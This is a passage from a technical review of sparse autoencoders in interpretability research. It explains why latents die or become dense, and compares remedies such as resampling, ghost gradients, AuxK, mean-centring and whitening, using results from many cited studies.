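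They then computed γ for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genome models, and compared it with the share of latents dead at the start. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 454 cases come from only 19 models, and neighbouring layers of one model tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than 454 independent cases would. However, the formulas have no fitted constants, and some of their predictions are very accurate. For AlphaFold3, which has a γ of about 15, the TopK formula predicts that 98% of latents are dead at the start, and about 98% were.

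The result depends on rescaling each token's activations to a common size before computing γ. Simon and colleagues justify this by noting that multiplying a token's activations by a positive number doesn't change which latents rank highest. Without rescaling, activations of very different sizes inflate σ and hide the offset. For the vision model DINOv3-7B, γ computed without rescaling had a correlation of −0.61 with death across layers, so layers with higher γ tended to have fewer dead latents.

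The ReLU formula overestimates death in some layers because their signals take extreme values more often than normally distributed signals would. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. Some latents predicted to be dead therefore activate on a few unusual inputs. With γ = 8, raising C from 4.26 to 8 would lower the predicted death rate from 30% to 16%.

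The formulas apply only to the start of training. At one layer of GPT-2, 32.7% of latents were dead at the start, but SAEs trained on GPT-2 can end up with almost none. Dead latents recover slowly when γ is high. At a middle layer of ESM3, where γ was about 8, around 75% of latents were still dead after training. Subtracting the average activation beforehand prevents latents from dying for this reason.

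### Variation in too few directions

In the genome model Evo1, even after subtracting the average, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) account for 99% of the variance.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the activations vary along only one direction u and average zero. Every pre-activation is then c(w · u), where only the number c depends on the input. The latents with the largest w · u rank highest when c is positive, and those with the most negative w · u rank highest when c is negative. With k = 64, only 128 of 8,192 latents can be selected, and the other 98.4% are dead. The TopK rule causes these deaths, since with a plain ReLU encoder every latent would be active for some inputs.

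In Evo1, the pre-activations of live latents had a median variance 2.9 times that of dead ones. Variance doesn't fully determine which latents die, because a latent with moderate variance can still be dead if its pre-activation rises and falls with a stronger latent's and so never outranks it. When Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance across directions, the death rate at the start fell steadily from 73% to zero. This is good evidence that the uneven variance caused the deaths.

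The derivation of γ misses this effect because it assumes that every latent's signal varies by about the same amount. A separate measure, effective rank, shows how many directions the activations really use:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Simon and colleagues define pᵢ as direction i's share of the total variance. If all d directions vary equally, the effective rank is d, and if only one varies, it is 1. They report that a substantial share of latents still die after centring when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This threshold is only a rough guide. A layer of ESM3 with an effective rank of 1.44% of its dimensions still had 20.8% dead latents, but a layer of the vision model DINOv2-L, with an even lower 1.30%, had only 2.3%.

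Wang and colleagues had already linked low rank to dead latents in less extreme cases. They studied the outputs of attention layers, whose effective rank is about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. These percentages aren't comparable with Simon and colleagues' 2%, because Wang and colleagues calculate pᵢ from standard deviations instead of variances. For two directions with standard deviations of 10 and 1, their method gives an effective rank of 1.36, while using variances gives 1.06.

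Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64, show a clear difference between the two kinds of activation:

| Activations | Effective rank (out of 4,096) | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 0.06% |
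| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 8.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.09% |

Among the residual streams, layer 15 has far more dead latents than the other two layers, although its effective rank is almost the same. A constant offset in the activations might explain this. It wouldn't change the measured rank, because Wang and colleagues subtract the average first, but it could affect their SAEs, which start with biases of zero. The researchers consider the link between low rank and dead latents strong but the mechanism unresolved, and mention training dynamics and competition between latents as possible causes.

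### Overlapping dictionary directions

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to the dictionary itself. They treat an SAE's encoder as a faster substitute for the LASSO, which searches for the best sparse code for each input separately. A large dictionary has many overlapping directions. If two of them are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can move the best code from one to the other. An encoder with a single layer of weights and a ReLU has trouble reproducing such jumps, and they argue that this leaves some latents permanently off.

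A test of this idea used artificial data built from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active in each example. Few latents died when the directions were independent, but when each direction was mostly made of one shared component, 97.7% of the latents in a TopK SAE with k = 16 were dead.

This test cannot separate overlap from the causes Simon and colleagues identified. If the 16 active coefficients are positive and equal, their shared components add up to a nearly constant offset, with a γ of about 12. For a TopK SAE with 1,024 latents, the formula predicts that about 96% are dead before training. If the coefficients have mixed signs, the offset disappears, but about 90% of the variance lies along the shared direction, which is the low-rank problem.

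Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, using no method for reviving dead latents. Between 80% and 88% of the latents were dead, and some dictionary directions were nearly identical. An alternative SAE designed to handle overlapping directions still had 39–55% dead latents and reconstructed the activations less accurately. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some of its latents may be too specialised to activate in only about 400 million tokens of training. Overlap may well contribute to latents dying, but these results don't show how much.

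### Death during training

Latents that are alive at the start can still die if the sparsity penalty is too strong. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, after subtracting the average activation so that no latents started out dead. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, about 80% died during training. How quickly the penalty takes effect may also matter. *SynthSAEBench* raised its L1 coefficient gradually over the first third of training and had no trouble with dead latents. In TopK SAEs, lowering k during training can kill latents in a similar way.

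Large steps can push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every input, as they do in ordinary networks. The evidence for SAEs is less consistent. Simon and colleagues state that a high learning rate alone can raise the death rate above 90%, with or without centring. But they also report that centred SAEs trained on artificial data had fewer than 6% dead latents at every learning rate they tried, across a hundredfold range.

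As in ordinary networks, the Adam optimizer makes disproportionately large updates to latents that fire after being inactive for a long time. Wang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, attribute this to stale momentum that builds up during the inactivity, but Adam's momentum shrinks when the gradient is zero.

With batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires on one token in ten million gets a gradient only about once every 2,400 steps. The update that follows can be large enough to switch the latent off again. As this explanation predicts, an optimizer that updates only active latents greatly reduced the number of dead latents in Wang and colleagues' largest SAEs, which had about a million latents.

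## Reviving dead latents and preventing their death

A dead latent gets no gradient from a sparse autoencoder's ordinary loss, so reviving it usually requires an extra step in training. Methods from 2023 and 2024 mostly gave dead latents new weights or an artificial gradient. Later work focuses more on how the autoencoder is initialized, since many latents are dead before training begins.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

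In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues used resampling. It resembles the resets for ordinary networks, but the new weights come from badly reconstructed inputs instead of random numbers. They resampled at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, as follows:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on a large random set of inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
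4. Scale that input to length 1 and make it the latent's dictionary direction.
5. Give the encoder weights the same direction, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's running averages for everything that changed.

Because the loss is squared, an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be selected. The new latent points towards an input that the live latents reconstruct badly, so it can improve the reconstruction. Its small encoder weights keep its first activations weak, which limits how much it disturbs the rest of the SAE.

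Resampling is unlikely to help if the activations have a large constant offset that the SAE doesn't subtract. If the offset is γ times as large as an input's typical deviation from the average activation, the cosine similarity between a typical input and that average is about γ/√(γ² + 1), or 0.99 at γ = 8. Nearly every resampled latent would then point along the average and become dense, firing on every input.

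*Ghost Grads* (Jermyn and Templeton, 2024) introduced ghost gradients as an improvement on resampling. At each step, the SAE makes a second reconstruction from the dead latents alone, using eᶻ in place of the ReLU. The method scales this reconstruction to half the length of the SAE's current error and adds a loss for the difference between the scaled reconstruction and the error. Because eᶻ has a positive slope everywhere, every dead latent gets some gradient.

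Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients in ReLU SAEs helped somewhat with latents that had died under a strong L1 penalty, but not with those that were dead because of an offset. They suspect that the exponential causes the failure, since it is 0.37 at z = −1 but only 0.00005 at z = −10. The rescaling in Jermyn and Templeton's recipe would cancel any factor that all the dead latents share, but not the differences between them, so a latent at z = −2 would still get about 3,000 times as much gradient as one at z = −10.

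Resampling seems to have fallen out of use. In 2026, Simon and colleagues described it as earlier work and compared their method with ghost gradients and AuxK, a remedy still common in TopK SAEs.

### AuxK and tied initialization

AuxK comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It asks the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed. If e = x − x̂ is the SAE's error on an input, the loss becomes

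‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where ê is a reconstruction of the error from the dead latents with the highest pre-activations. Simon and colleagues set α to 1/32.

Suppose the error e is (2, 1) and there are two dead latents. One has the direction (1, 0) and a pre-activation of 0.5, too low to be among the top k. The other has the direction (0, 1) and a pre-activation of −3. AuxK applies a ReLU before reconstructing the error, so the reconstruction ê is (0.5, 0). The derivative of ‖e − ê‖² with respect to the first pre-activation is −3, so gradient descent raises that pre-activation. The second latent could supply the missing second component, but the ReLU sets its activation to zero and it gets no gradient.

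The same paper combines AuxK with tied initialization, which starts each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its dictionary entry. A latent then fires on inputs that its direction can help to reconstruct. For example, the input (3, 1) has a squared error of 10 when no latent fires. A latent with (1, 0) as both its encoder weights and its direction outputs 3 and reduces the squared error to 1. A latent with encoder weights of (0, 1) and a direction of (−1, 0) would output 1 and increase the squared error to 17, so training would push its output towards zero.

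Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in the paper's tests. With both, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, which leaves about 14.9 million alive. An earlier SAE by Templeton and colleagues had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. The two SAEs were trained on different language models, so the comparison is rough.

### How dead latents recover without help

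Some dead latents revive in ordinary training. Simon and colleagues trained small TopK SAEs on artificial activations for up to 2 million steps, or about 8 billion examples. Recovery took a few hundred thousand steps when γ was low, but 75–90% of the latents were still dead at the end of training when γ was 30 or more.

At γ = 20, dead latents that had positive pre-activations but never reached the top k revived within about 200,000 steps. Dead latents with negative pre-activations on every input recovered much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps.

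Simon and colleagues then froze the bias b, which the encoder subtracts from every input and the decoder adds back. The first group revived almost as before, but none of the second group revived. The first group needed only the live latents to become less active, which lowers the threshold for selection, while the second needed b to absorb the average activation.

The falling threshold also kills latents. Live latents first grow to reconstruct the average activation, then shrink once they have captured it. Some shrink until they are below zero on every input. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled half of the revivals. At γ = 30, the share of latents excluded by TopK fell by 32 percentage points, but the share below zero on every input rose by 31, so the total share of dead latents hardly changed. With real activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the first share fell by 79 points and the second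 rose by 76.

### Why the bias learns slowly

At γ = 5 or less, the bias learned about 99% of the average activation within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had learned about 90% at γ = 20 and only 50–70% at γ = 30 or more.

The bias learns slowly because its effect doesn't grow with the size of the input. Suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000. Changing a latent's weight on that dimension by 0.001 shifts its pre-activation by 1, whereas changing the bias by 0.001 shifts it by at most 0.001 if the encoder weights have length 1. The live latents therefore learn the average first, which removes most of the error that would have pushed the bias in the right direction. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights at γ = 20, the bias learned 99% of the average in about 120,000 steps. With the weights free to change, it had learned only 87% after a million steps.

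In real models, the distance can be too large for the bias to cover during training. Optimizers such as Adam move each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.001, the bias can move by about 100 in any one dimension in 100,000 steps. AlphaFold3's average activation has a length of about 80,000, with a few dimensions far larger than the rest. The bias should therefore cover only a fraction of a percent of the distance, and Simon and colleagues measured less than 0.3%.

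γ predicts how many latents start out dead but not how fast they recover. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both SAEs started with about 98% of their latents dead. The average activation is about 160 times smaller in ESM3 than in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of latents were dead in the ESM3 SAE and 98% were still dead in the AlphaFold3 SAE.

### When AuxK helps

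In these experiments, AuxK mainly helped by preventing new deaths. It gives a gradient to latents that are positive but outside the top k, which keeps them from dropping below zero as the threshold falls. It prevented nearly all of these deaths up to γ = 20, but almost none at γ = 30. At γ = 30, most of the latents below zero had been negative from the start, and AuxK's ReLU gives them no gradient. AuxK doesn't make the bias learn faster, and latents excluded by TopK revive on about the same schedule with or without it.

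At layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, then reduced it no further. Results at higher γ are less consistent. In one artificial test with γ = 40, AuxK eliminated nearly all dead latents after about 800,000 steps. In another with the same γ and 8,192 latents, more than 84% were dead at all but the highest learning rate.

AuxK worked much better on the text embeddings in *Explanations that Transfer*, which come from Google's Gemini embedding model. It reduced the average number of dead latents, out of 9,216, from 2,713 to 38 at k = 64 and from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128, though results varied considerably between the three training runs. The bias in these SAEs already started at a central point of the data, so a constant offset probably didn't kill the latents. That may be why AuxK revived so many.

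### A leaky rectifier inside AuxK

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, changed AuxK so that it also reaches latents with negative pre-activations. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on models that process both images and text, and tried three replacements for the ReLU in the auxiliary loss:

- Using the pre-activations unchanged made the auxiliary reconstruction 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was meant to match.
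- Softplus outputs about 0.69 at z = 0, so many latents near zero together added a large constant to the reconstruction.
- A leaky rectifier with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs avoided both problems.

Maas and colleagues tried a leaky rectifier with the same slope in speech networks in 2013. Here it appears only in the auxiliary loss, so the SAE's normal output still has exact zeros.

Yao and colleagues checked on artificial data that latents with negative pre-activations now get a gradient. They did not report how many latents the change revives, and a gradient alone doesn't guarantee revival. For a latent with direction d and a negative pre-activation z, the derivative of the auxiliary loss is

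∂‖e − ê‖²/∂z = −0.02 · d · (e − ê)

The leaky loss pushes z up only if d points roughly the same way as the remaining error. With tied weights, a latent that is dead because of an offset points away from the average activation, so the loss pushes its z further down while the error still contains part of that average. The method should therefore work better once the SAE has learned the average.

### Starting from the average activation

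The slow learning of the bias can be avoided by setting b to the average activation μ before training. The pre-activation is then

z = w · (x − μ) + b_enc

so the constant part that kept many latents permanently off disappears. This is equivalent to subtracting the average from every input, or mean-centering, and it adds no computation because the SAE already has this bias.

In Simon and colleagues' tests, centring reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero for ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. At layer 24 of ESM3, the dead share stayed near zero throughout training. Centring made little difference for GPT-2 and other models with a low γ.

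Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already started the bias at the centre of the data in 2023, but the company left this step out of later SAEs. Simon and colleagues contributed an explanation of when it matters.

The choice of average can be important. A few tokens with extremely large activations can pull the ordinary mean far from the typical token. For the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 101, the mean is 21, so subtracting it moves the typical value to −20 and creates a new offset. The median is 1, which avoids this. The equivalent for vectors is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. On 15 of 19 models, the two choices gave nearly the same centre. On the other four, the shares of latents dead at the start were very different in the worst-affected layers:

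| Model and layer | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Conerly and colleagues (2025), in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, set each latent's encoder bias so that it fires at a chosen rate from the start. Suppose the target is 1% of inputs, and a latent's weighted input is normally distributed with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 1. A bias of 7.67 puts the top 1% above zero. For a latent with a mean of +10, the right bias is −12.33. This cancels each latent's offset and also prevents latents from starting out always on. The method protects less well against dead latents in a TopK SAE, where a latent with a positive pre-activation still outputs zero if enough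 others are larger.

### When centring is not enough

Centring can still leave many latents dead when the activations vary along only a few directions, as in Evo1. Simon and colleagues solved this with whitening, which rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each one by its standard deviation. All directions then vary equally, so no small group of latents can take every place in the top k. The table shows the share of latents that were dead at the start of training:

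| Model and layer | Effective rank (% of dimensions) | No preprocessing | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.53% | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |

Scaling each original dimension to the same variance, without the rotation, reduced Evo1's figure only from 73% to 49%, because scaling alone doesn't remove the correlations between dimensions.

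Whitening also changes what the SAE learns. If one direction has a variance of 1,000 and another has a variance of 1, ignoring the second normally adds 0.1% of the total variance to the error. After whitening, it adds 50%. This is a disadvantage if the small directions are mostly noise. However, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) found in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* that whitening improved SAEs on a standard set of tests. Partial whitening may be enough to prevent dead latents, since Evo1's disappeared when the adjustment was about 60% complete, which reduces a variance ratio of 1,000 to about 16.

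Wang and colleagues' alternative, Active Subspace Initialization, leaves the data unchanged and initializes all the latents within the span of the directions along which the data vary most. It uses 768 directions by default. This suits attention outputs, which vary along more than a thousand directions, but the effective rank was only 3 to 31 in the worst layers that Simon and colleagues studied. For Evo1, the method worked only with one or two directions, so the whole dictionary had to start on a line or a plane.

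With any of these starting points, the training objective can still kill latents later. Yao and colleagues trained an SAE both to reconstruct activations and to match image regions with the phrases that describe them. When they trained for both from the beginning, 3,371 of 8,192 latents died, despite an extra loss meant to spread activity across the latents. Training on reconstruction alone for the first 6,000 steps reduced the number of dead latents to 142, and finishing the reconstruction training before adding the other goals reduced it to 56.

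### Whether revived latents are useful

A latent counts as alive if it fires at all, even if it represents nothing useful. But there is good evidence that large numbers of dead latents do harm. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that they make reconstruction substantially worse. *SynthSAEBench* finds that Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, recover known features less well when few latents are active. It attributes this to dead latents rather than to the Matryoshka design.

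The most direct evidence that preventing death helps comes from ESM3. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from a protein database and counted how many had at least one latent that detected them well (an F1 score above 0.7, which requires both few false alarms and few misses):

| Latents in the SAE | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
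| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. On artificial data with γ = 40, the average similarity between the true features and their closest dictionary directions rose from 0.38 to 0.97. These gains don't all come from having more live latents, because centring also means that the latents that were already alive no longer have to represent the average input.

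Many of those additional latents may be of little use. Simon and colleagues also used a separate model to score each latent by how similar its most strongly activating inputs were to each other. In the uncentred ESM3 SAE with 8,192 latents, about 1,400 were alive. With centring, almost all were alive, but only about 5,000 scored above zero. Another preprocessing method, normalizing each token's activations separately, reduced the share of dead latents in ESM3 from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than with no preprocessing.

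The medical search experiment in *Explanations that Transfer* is the clearest case of revival without a benefit. AuxK revived more than 2,600 latents at k = 64, but search quality on the training dataset did not improve. On five other datasets, tested at two values of k, quality was about the same in seven comparisons and lower in three. The largest drop was from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point scale. One possible reason is that AuxK trains latents on the SAE's remaining error, which can include noise and details that don't matter for search. Repeating the searches with only the revived latents switched off would show whether they caused the drop.

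## Dense latents: artefact or real feature

Dense latents, which activate on more than 10% of tokens, are the opposite problem to dead ones. An SAE is meant to describe each token by a few specific concepts, and a latent active on 40% of tokens is unlikely to stand for one. The texts that activate it often have nothing obvious in common. Dense latents also take up much of the code. In a TopK SAE with k = 64, fifty latents each active on 40% of tokens fill an average of 20 of the 64 places per token.

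An average interpretability score over all latents can hide dense latents that are hard to explain. In research notes from Google DeepMind (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a few dense latents reconstruct the whole input while all the others detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens. With 4,000 dense latents and 96,000 pair detectors, 96% of the latents would be easy to explain, but the dense ones would do almost all the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it activates.

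Researchers disagree about where dense latents come from. Some think they are artefacts and that a better-trained SAE would have few of them. Others think the language model's activations carry some information on most tokens, such as the position in the text, and that dense latents represent this information.

### Opposite latents as a sign of failed optimization

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao and colleagues, describes the densest latents in a range of SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same ones kept recurring:

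- One latent, active on about 40% of tokens, gets stronger later in the text, and another, active on about 35%, is stronger near the beginning.
- One is active on about 30% of tokens. It usually has a value near 14.7 on the first token and much smaller values elsewhere, which seem meaningless.
- One is active on about 20% of tokens and responds most strongly to repetitive text, such as a series of dates.

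The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have an opposite, a latent whose dictionary direction had a cosine similarity close to −1 with theirs. The less dense latent in each pair never seemed interpretable. Gao and colleagues conjecture that these pairs are symptoms of failed optimization, in which one latent activates when it shouldn't and the other cancels the error. Suppose the first-token latent has direction d and wrongly adds 0.5d to the reconstruction of a later token. An opposite latent with a value of 0.5 then adds −0.5d, cancelling the error. The second latent would be unnecessary if the encoder had given the first a value of zero.

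Two latents can cancel only if both are active on the same token. But *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most dense latents have an opposite that is never active at the same time. The conjecture can't explain these pairs, though it may still be right about some others in GPT-2 small. The same dense latents also recur in differently trained SAEs, which suggests that something in GPT-2's activations gives rise to them.

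### Dense latents and the choice of L0

There is better evidence that a badly chosen L0 can cause dense latents. In a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512, the average activation frequency is 25%, so at least a sixth of the latents must be dense.

GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 dimensions. When k is close to that number, an SAE can reconstruct them well by learning the directions with the most variance and using those on almost every token. It could in principle avoid dense latents, since with 32,768 latents and k = 512, each latent is active on an average of only 1.6% of tokens. Gao and colleagues found many dense latents in some SAEs from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512, where latents were also noticeably less interpretable. Many SAEs have a much lower L0, however, so a large k can't be the only cause.

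An L0 that is too low causes a different problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with five known features, each present in 40% of examples, so two were present on average. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away, and its latents for the other four features each took on a component of feature 0.

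In this case, the problem came from the objective, which the optimizer had minimized successfully. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Mixing was worst in the latents for the most frequent features, so a low L0 could make a dense latent uninterpretable even if it represents a real feature.

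The same test is evidence that density alone is not a defect. The features' frequencies ranged from 5% to 34.5%, so about 40 of the 50 would count as dense. With the correct L0, the SAE learned them all. But the data were built from dense features, so the test can't show whether language models contain dense features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on two small language models, worked best at an L0 of about 200, judged by how well a few latents could identify known concepts. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. These experiments measured mixing rather than the number of dense latents, so they support the artefact view only indirectly.

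### Removing the dense subspace

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), makes the most detailed case for the other side. Its main experiment tests whether dense latents depend on something in the language model's activations:

1. Train a TopK SAE on layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B and find its dense latents.
2. Find the subspace that their directions span, meaning every vector that can be built by adding multiples of those directions.
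3. Remove the part of each activation vector that lies in this subspace.
4. Train a new SAE on what is left.

As a control, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. Whether the SAEs had 16,384 or 32,768 latents, the one trained without the dense subspace had almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the SAE trained without the dense subspace too. Longer training doesn't remove dense latents, since their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

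Many dense latents come in opposite pairs that lie on the same line, so the dense latents probably span fewer dimensions than an equal number of other latents. The control therefore probably removed more dimensions than the dense subspace has, yet dense latents still appeared, which makes it a strong control in that respect. But the dense subspace may also contain much more of the variance, and the control doesn't match that.

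Sun and colleagues found further evidence by comparing the subspaces spanned by dense latents in SAEs trained separately on different layers of Gemma 2 2B. The subspaces for layers 0–4 were similar to each other, as were those for layers 10–22, while those for the last few layers differed from both groups. Subspaces spanned by randomly chosen non-dense latents hardly overlapped between layers.

### Why dense latents come in pairs

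Sun and colleagues measure how close a latent comes to having an exact opposite with an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here eᵢ is latent i's encoder weight vector, dᵢ is its dictionary direction, and cos is the cosine similarity. If another latent has similarities of −0.95 and −0.97 with latent i, their product is 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found that scores near 1 occurred only when both similarities were close to −1.

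Most latents with an activation frequency above 0.3 scored above 0.9. Dense latents also tended to have high scores in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in JumpReLU SAEs for two layers of Gemma 2 2B. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one model or one type of encoder.

The reason is probably the doubling that Glorot and colleagues noted in 2011. An SAE latent can't be negative, so a quantity c that varies in both directions along a line d needs one latent for each side:

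c · d = max(0, c) · d + max(0, −c) · (−d)

The two are never active together, as the workshop paper reports for most dense latents.

Suppose c follows a bell curve around zero, and one latent represents its positive values while another represents its negative values. With a plain ReLU, each latent is active on 50% of tokens. If each latent instead stays off when c is within half a standard deviation of zero, each is active on about 31%. A single quantity that is hardly ever exactly zero therefore appears as two latents that are each off most of the time. Counting dense latents can overstate the number of dense quantities by a factor of two.

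### Six classes of dense latents

To find out what dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues looked at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using published JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents each. They describe six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | A layer 5 latent marks the beginnings of paragraphs and is unaffected by extra line breaks |
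| Context-binding | The current topic within a text | A layer 12 pair separates casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token prediction | A layer 25 pair follows how uncertain the prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | A layer 25 latent, active on 16% of tokens, mainly affects the scores of tokens that start with R |
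| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | A layer 2 latent is active on words that carry much of the meaning |
| PCA | The direction with the most variance | A pair of opposite latents reconstructs most of this direction |

The position latents are the easiest to accept as real features. A model has to track its position in a sentence to predict a full stop, so this information is useful on every token. The dense position latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small seem to be of the same kind.

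Evidence for the context-binding class comes from a steering experiment. Gemma 2 2B continued a text three times, once normally and once with its activations pushed towards each latent of a pair. Another language model then judged which latent's activating passages each continuation resembled. For the layer 12 pair in the table, the judge found 4.3% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, but 71.1% when they came from other texts. This would be expected if the pair's meaning depends on the text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents could instead represent a general property that is hard to put into words.

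The alphabet latents show how arbitrary the 10% threshold can be. Layer 25 has 114 of them, but only 21 are dense. One for tokens beginning with "br" is active on 0.6% of tokens, yet it seems as meaningful as the denser ones for single letters.

The PCA class is the weakest evidence that dense latents are real features, since its latents have no obvious meaning. Changing the L0 or the dictionary size neither removed them nor added many more, so a badly chosen L0 is an unlikely cause. But they may still not be real features, because a direction can have high variance without representing anything in particular.

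The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, which would make them artefacts.

### The entropy experiment

The nullspace latents provide causal evidence that a dense direction matters to the model. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final vector by an unembedding matrix to score every possible next token. Some directions in the final vector hardly change these scores but account for much of the vector's length. In the layer 25 SAE, only about 0.4% of latents have more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three quarters of those latents are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of the SAE's dense latents.

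These directions can still affect the prediction because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the scores. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and the part in the weak directions has length 4. The total length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 leaves the useful part with a length of 0.6, compared with 1 if there were no weak part. The weak part would therefore reduce a difference of 2 between the scores of two candidate tokens to 1.2. The probability of the more likely token would fall from 88% to 77%, and the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, would rise from 0.53 to 0.78 bits.

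To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the variation along each nullspace latent's direction and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions. Some latents had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen ones, and removing one direction lowered the entropy considerably. The effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the rescaling factor at its original value, as expected if the direction works by changing the vector's length. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect, so not all of them help control entropy.

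### A real subspace without meaningful latents

The removal experiment shows that a particular subspace gives rise to dense latents, but not that each latent in it has its own meaning. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. If every dense latent stood for a separate feature of the model, the same latents should appear in each SAE.

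A sparsity penalty gives an SAE little reason to choose one set of dense directions over another. Suppose the activations contain two independent quantities, one along the horizontal axis and one along the vertical:

| | Latents along the axes | Latents turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Each quantity is positive on 1% of tokens and otherwise zero | L0 of 0.02 | L0 of about 0.04 |
| Each quantity is positive or negative on every token | L0 of 2 | L0 of 2 |

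In the first row, turning the latents means two are needed to represent one quantity, so the L0 nearly doubles and the penalty favours the correct directions. In the second row, two latents are active either way and both choices reconstruct the activations perfectly, so an SAE could learn latents that each mix both quantities. Sun and colleagues mention this possibility, which may explain why some latents seem to track both sentences and paragraphs.

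The entropy experiment has a similar limit. It removed all variation along a line, which both latents of a pair share, so it shows that the model uses that line but not that either latent has a separate role.

A dense subspace can also come from a large offset in the activations that stays the same from token to token. Simon and colleagues found that such an offset makes some latents always active, and removing its direction would remove those latents too. Some of Gemma's dense latents point along the SAE's decoder bias, which normally represents the average activation, so an offset may explain part of the dense subspace. The removal experiment can't rule this out.

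### A latent active on 99.3% of samples

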